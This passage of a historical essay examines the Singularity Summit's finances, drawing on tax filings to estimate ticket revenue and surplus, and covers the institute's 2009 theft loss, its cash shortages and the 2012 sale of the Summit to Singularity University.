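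People who didn't buy a ticket could wait for the recordings. The 2008 talks took many months to appear, and in 2009 a reader begged the institute to publish faster and get the sound right. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) linked to eight talks and panels, and later to twelve. Reinhart put the online audience at hundreds of thousands but gave no source, and watching one talk is hardly comparable to attending for two days. Still, if he was even roughly right, far more people watched the Summit for free than ever bought a ticket.

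Some readers wanted a live webcast as well. One suggested adding a chat room, which might also give distant supporters a feeling of community. The TransVision conference had done this in 2006, when the organisers projected the online discussion onto a wall of the hall and put questions from it to the speakers. Another reader objected that a webcast was a luxury for insiders and a nuisance to run, and that the important guests might not like being on camera. The reader who had suggested the chat room replied that the organisers could film the speeches and leave out the audience's questions. Someone else, perhaps thinking of ticket sales, warned the institute not to make the webcast too good.

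## What the accounts show, and the sale of the Summit

Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file an annual Form 990 with the IRS, the federal tax authority. They report what they received and spent, what they owned at the end of the year and what they paid their officers. Gifts and grants go under "contributions", while money earned from the organisation's own activities, such as conference fees, goes under "program service revenue". Investment income and gains from selling assets have their own lines.

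The figures below come from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in a database of these returns run by the news organisation ProPublica. The last row is for 2013, the first year without a Summit.

| Year | Contributions | Program service revenue | Asset sales | Total revenue | Program services as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $914,898 | 17.4% |
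| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 | 29.8% |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 | 18.1% |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 | 0.1% |

Program service revenue rose by more than three-quarters in 2011 and then levelled off. Its share of total revenue reached almost 30 per cent in 2011, partly because contributions fell by about $92,000 that year. The asset sales lowered its share in 2012, which would otherwise have been 22.7 per cent. Even at its highest, program service revenue was less than half of what donors gave.

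For 2009 there is only a total, $631,794 in gross receipts, which Willey emailed to Karnofsky after the February 2011 interview. Gross receipts are everything a nonprofit takes in, including gifts, and how much came from the Summit is unknown. ProPublica has no extracted figures for that year. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page links to the full return, along with the institute's filings for every other year from 2000 to 2022.

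### How much of this was Summit money

Reinhart wrote in 2011 that all the institute's program service revenue came from the Summit. The best evidence that this was also true in later years is that the revenue fell to $1,203 in 2013. If another paid activity had produced much of the earlier income, it must have ended when the Summit did.

In 2011 the institute ran two courses in rational thinking, the Rationality Minicamp and the Rationality Boot Camp. By December 2012 a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over this work. It is unclear whether participants paid for the courses. If they did, their fees would be in the same line of the accounts as the Summit's, and the figures for 2011 and perhaps 2012 would overstate what the Summit earned.

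The figure on this line could also be too low. McCabe described a ticket as a donation in 2010, and if the staff who did the books took the same view, they would have entered some ticket money under contributions. This could easily have happened, since the PayPal records that gave Anissimov trouble mixed Summit payments with gifts. Sponsorship money may be in either line, depending on whether a company was buying advertising or only received public thanks.

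Forbes reported that 800 people attended in 2009 and that tickets were $498. If all 800 had paid that price, the institute would have earned $398,400, over $100,000 more than the program service revenue it reported in any of the next three years. That would also have left only about $233,000 of its 2009 receipts for gifts, and three donors together had given more than that in 2007. Many of the 800 must therefore have paid less, or nothing, unless the institute booked much of their money elsewhere. Speakers, journalists and volunteers presumably did not buy tickets, and others paid less because of discounts.

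The same calculation gives $159 a head for 2010, if about 1,000 people came, as the institute's plan may imply. That is well under half the cheapest student price of $385. The figure rises to about $400 for 2011, when 700 people came, and to almost $490 for 2012, when a little over 600 came, so the institute seems to have earned more each year from fewer people.

The Institute may have given away fewer seats or found sponsors, and fees for the rationality courses may account for part of the rise. But a change in bookkeeping could also explain it. If staff recorded many ticket sales as donations in 2010 and stopped doing so in 2011, the Summit's real income grew much less than the table suggests.

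### Whether the Summit made a surplus

The early Summits lost money. The first was free, and Reinhart found from the institute's filing for 2007 that the second cost $101,577, about twice the reported income from tickets. The institute had spread that cost over several expense categories. He suggested that it itemise its programme spending in more detail for donors, although the tax rules did not require this.

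By 2011 three sources agreed that the Summit was paying for itself:

| Source | Date | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | February 2011 | "(slightly) revenue-positive" |
| Reinhart | Spring 2011 | Surplus revenue in 2010 |
| Singularity Institute | August 2011 | "beginning to yield a profit" |

All three judgements probably come from the same few people at the institute, though those people were also the ones who knew whether the Summit made money. Karnofsky was recording what people at the institute told him. Reinhart had first judged that the Summit was roughly breaking even, and he did not yet have the 2010 filing when he wrote that it had made a surplus that year. The correction most likely came from members of the institute, whom he had been talking to.

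ProPublica's summary gives the institute's total expenses but does not list the Summit's separately. A rough estimate for 2010 can start from the $500,000 or so that the institute told Karnofsky it spent in a year. The institute gave this figure after listing four salaries and the Fellows program, which total about $406,000, and saying only that the Summit made slightly more than it cost. The figure seems to exclude the Summit's costs because the Summit's own income covered them.

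The 2010 filing lists total expenses of $644,669, about $145,000 more than the $500,000. If that difference was the cost of the Summit, the event made about $14,000 on an income of $158,891, which would fit the word "slightly" well. But the $500,000 was a round number, and if it was three per cent too high, there would be no surplus.

This surplus almost certainly left out staff pay. In the list Karnofsky wrote down, Willey's and Vassar's salaries were separate from the Summit. If Willey spent a third of her working year on the conference, that third of her salary would be nearly $17,000, enough to turn a $14,000 profit into a small loss. The 2010 Summit therefore roughly broke even when all costs are counted.

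The Summit's finances are harder to work out for 2011. The institute as a whole spent $955,744 that year, $311,000 more than the year before, and ended it with a deficit of $9,388. The Summit, the rationality courses and the new staff may each have contributed to the rise in spending.

The institute's spending on everything except salaries fell by $485,000 the year after the last Summit, from about $886,000 in 2012 to $401,000 in 2013. The Summit must explain a good part of this drop. The departure of the rationality training explains some of it too, but there is no way to tell how much from the totals. Program service revenue in 2012 was $295,086, so if the Summit accounted for more than that amount of the drop, the 2012 edition lost money, at least before any sponsorship that the institute had entered as a contribution. It could also have made a profit, but nobody at the institute seems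 to have published a profit figure.

McCabe had promised buyers that almost all of their fees would be available for research. With a surplus of $14,000, less than a tenth of the 2010 fees would have been. The promise could be true of one additional ticket, though McCabe did not put it that way. Once the institute had paid for the hall and the speakers' travel, another visitor cost it little more than the catering, and most of that visitor's $485 could go to other work, but the first few hundred buyers were paying for the hall.

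### The theft of 2009 and the shortage of cash

In November 2009, a month after the first New York Summit, the institute discovered that a contractor had taken money from it. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year. Timelines quotes the institute's filing, which refers to a contractor, but elsewhere attributes the theft to two former employees. The filing is the better source on this point.

Nothing connects the missing money to the Summit. The loss fell on the whole institute and equalled almost a fifth of its receipts for 2009. It was about eight times the surplus that the Summit may have made the following year, so controlling its bank account mattered far more to the institute than making the conference slightly more profitable.

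The main source for the controls that followed is a comment under Reinhart's study by someone familiar with the institute's affairs. Board members could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed, and three of its five members were major recent donors with good reason to watch how the institute spent their money. The other two were Vassar and Yudkowsky. The commenter wrote that the institute had pressed criminal charges instead of suing, to deter others.

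Some readers were not reassured. One called it "totally embarrassing" that an organisation meant to reduce risks to humanity had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk, and asked for the police report and the contractor's contract. Another thought the failure of financial controls was evidence that other safeguards might fail too, which could matter if the institute ever had dangerous research to protect.

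In its plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute proposed more formal safeguards: publishing its tax filings and a set of audited accounts, adopting policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, and having five independent board members. It carried out much of this, but slowly. According to MIRI, independent accountants reviewed its books for each year from 2012 to 2015 and audited them from 2016 on. A review is a lighter check than an audit, because the accountant mostly questions the staff and looks for odd figures, without testing the records behind them. Independent accountants therefore neither reviewed nor audited the institute's accounts for the first three Summits under Vassar and Willey, and only reviewed those for the last.

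The plan also mentions "recurring cash-flow pinches" from paying staff and renting event spaces. The institute wanted lines of credit to get through them. A conference makes such shortages worse even if it breaks even over the year, because the organisers have to commit money to a hall long before the last tickets are sold. The discounts for early buyers would have helped by bringing in some of the fees by July for an event in August, although the sources do not give this as the reason for them.

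The institute started 2010 with net assets of only about $170,000, judging by its surplus of $270,229 that year and its year-end net assets of $439,831. That was roughly three months' spending. Reinhart advised it to build a reserve that would last a year. In 2011 its net assets fell slightly, while its spending grew by almost half.

So the institute also asked donors to help pay for the Summit. In the July 2012 newsletter, Muehlhauser (2012) announced that the institute had secured $150,000 in matching funds, and asked supporters to give the same amount "to help fund our research program and stage the upcoming" Summit. Donors who cared about research were now helping to pay for the conference, at least until the ticket money came in, although buyers had heard two years earlier that their tickets would pay for research. Muehlhauser did not say how much of the $300,000 the Summit would need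 or whether the institute expected to recover it.

### The sale to Singularity University

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit. It was also buying the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org, which the institute had made its main address that summer. The institute would continue under a new name, not yet chosen, and would remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years". Neither organisation gave a price in its announcement.

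The change of name was meant to reduce confusion between the institute and Singularity University. People had been confusing the two for years, as the complaint on Aaronson's blog about Singularity University's fees shows, and the confusion would have been worse if the university had owned the Singularity Summit while the institute was still called the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser added that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000. The institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013 and moved its website in February. According to Timelines, the old address still sent visitors to the new site in early July but was run by Singularity University by August.

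Kurzweil had ties to both sides, since he had also co-founded Singularity University and was its chancellor at the time of the sale. His role in the negotiations, if any, is unclear.

Singularity University wanted a larger event than the one it had bought. It planned to organise the Summit around the subjects it already taught, which included energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design as well as AI. Its chief executive, Rob Nail, saw the conference as a way to add to the university's teaching material and international network. These plans would have taken the Summit even further from the institute's research and suited a school for business leaders better than a group trying to make AI safe.

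Muehlhauser explained the institute's reasons in its December newsletter. He wrote that it had concentrated for twelve years on building a movement, through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant that the institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. In 2013 it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. He said in the sale announcement that the institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

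The Singularity Institute told supporters in a newsletter that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not support daily operations or other programmes. The institute therefore relied on donors for its ordinary expenses. In the same newsletter it asked them for $115,000 by 5 January, which several large donors had promised to match.

The accounts give some idea of the Summit's price. The institute reported nothing under asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012, the year it sold the Summit in December. Most of the 2012 figure probably came from Singularity University. The $365,806 reported in 2013 is harder to attribute. It could be a second payment for the Summit, which would make the total price up to about $698,000, or it could be a gain on investments. In 2014 the same line was minus $129,329, so by then the institute was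 certainly selling other things. ProPublica's summary does not name the assets or the buyers. Any breakdown would be in the full returns and the accountants' reports.

Even the lower figure would have been a good price for the institute. It is more than the institute's program service revenue for 2012, before costs, and the Summit would have needed more than twenty years to earn as much at the surplus estimated for 2010. The institute's finances were much stronger a year after the sale. Its net assets rose to $1,778,189 by the end of 2013, about two and a half times its spending that year, though this was due more to higher contributions and lower spending than to the asset sales.

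It is not clear that the institute ever co-produced another Summit. Timelines says that Singularity University did not continue the original tradition, but that a later conference series, EA Global, had some of the Summit's characteristics. EA Global is for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Willey Labenz organised it in some years.
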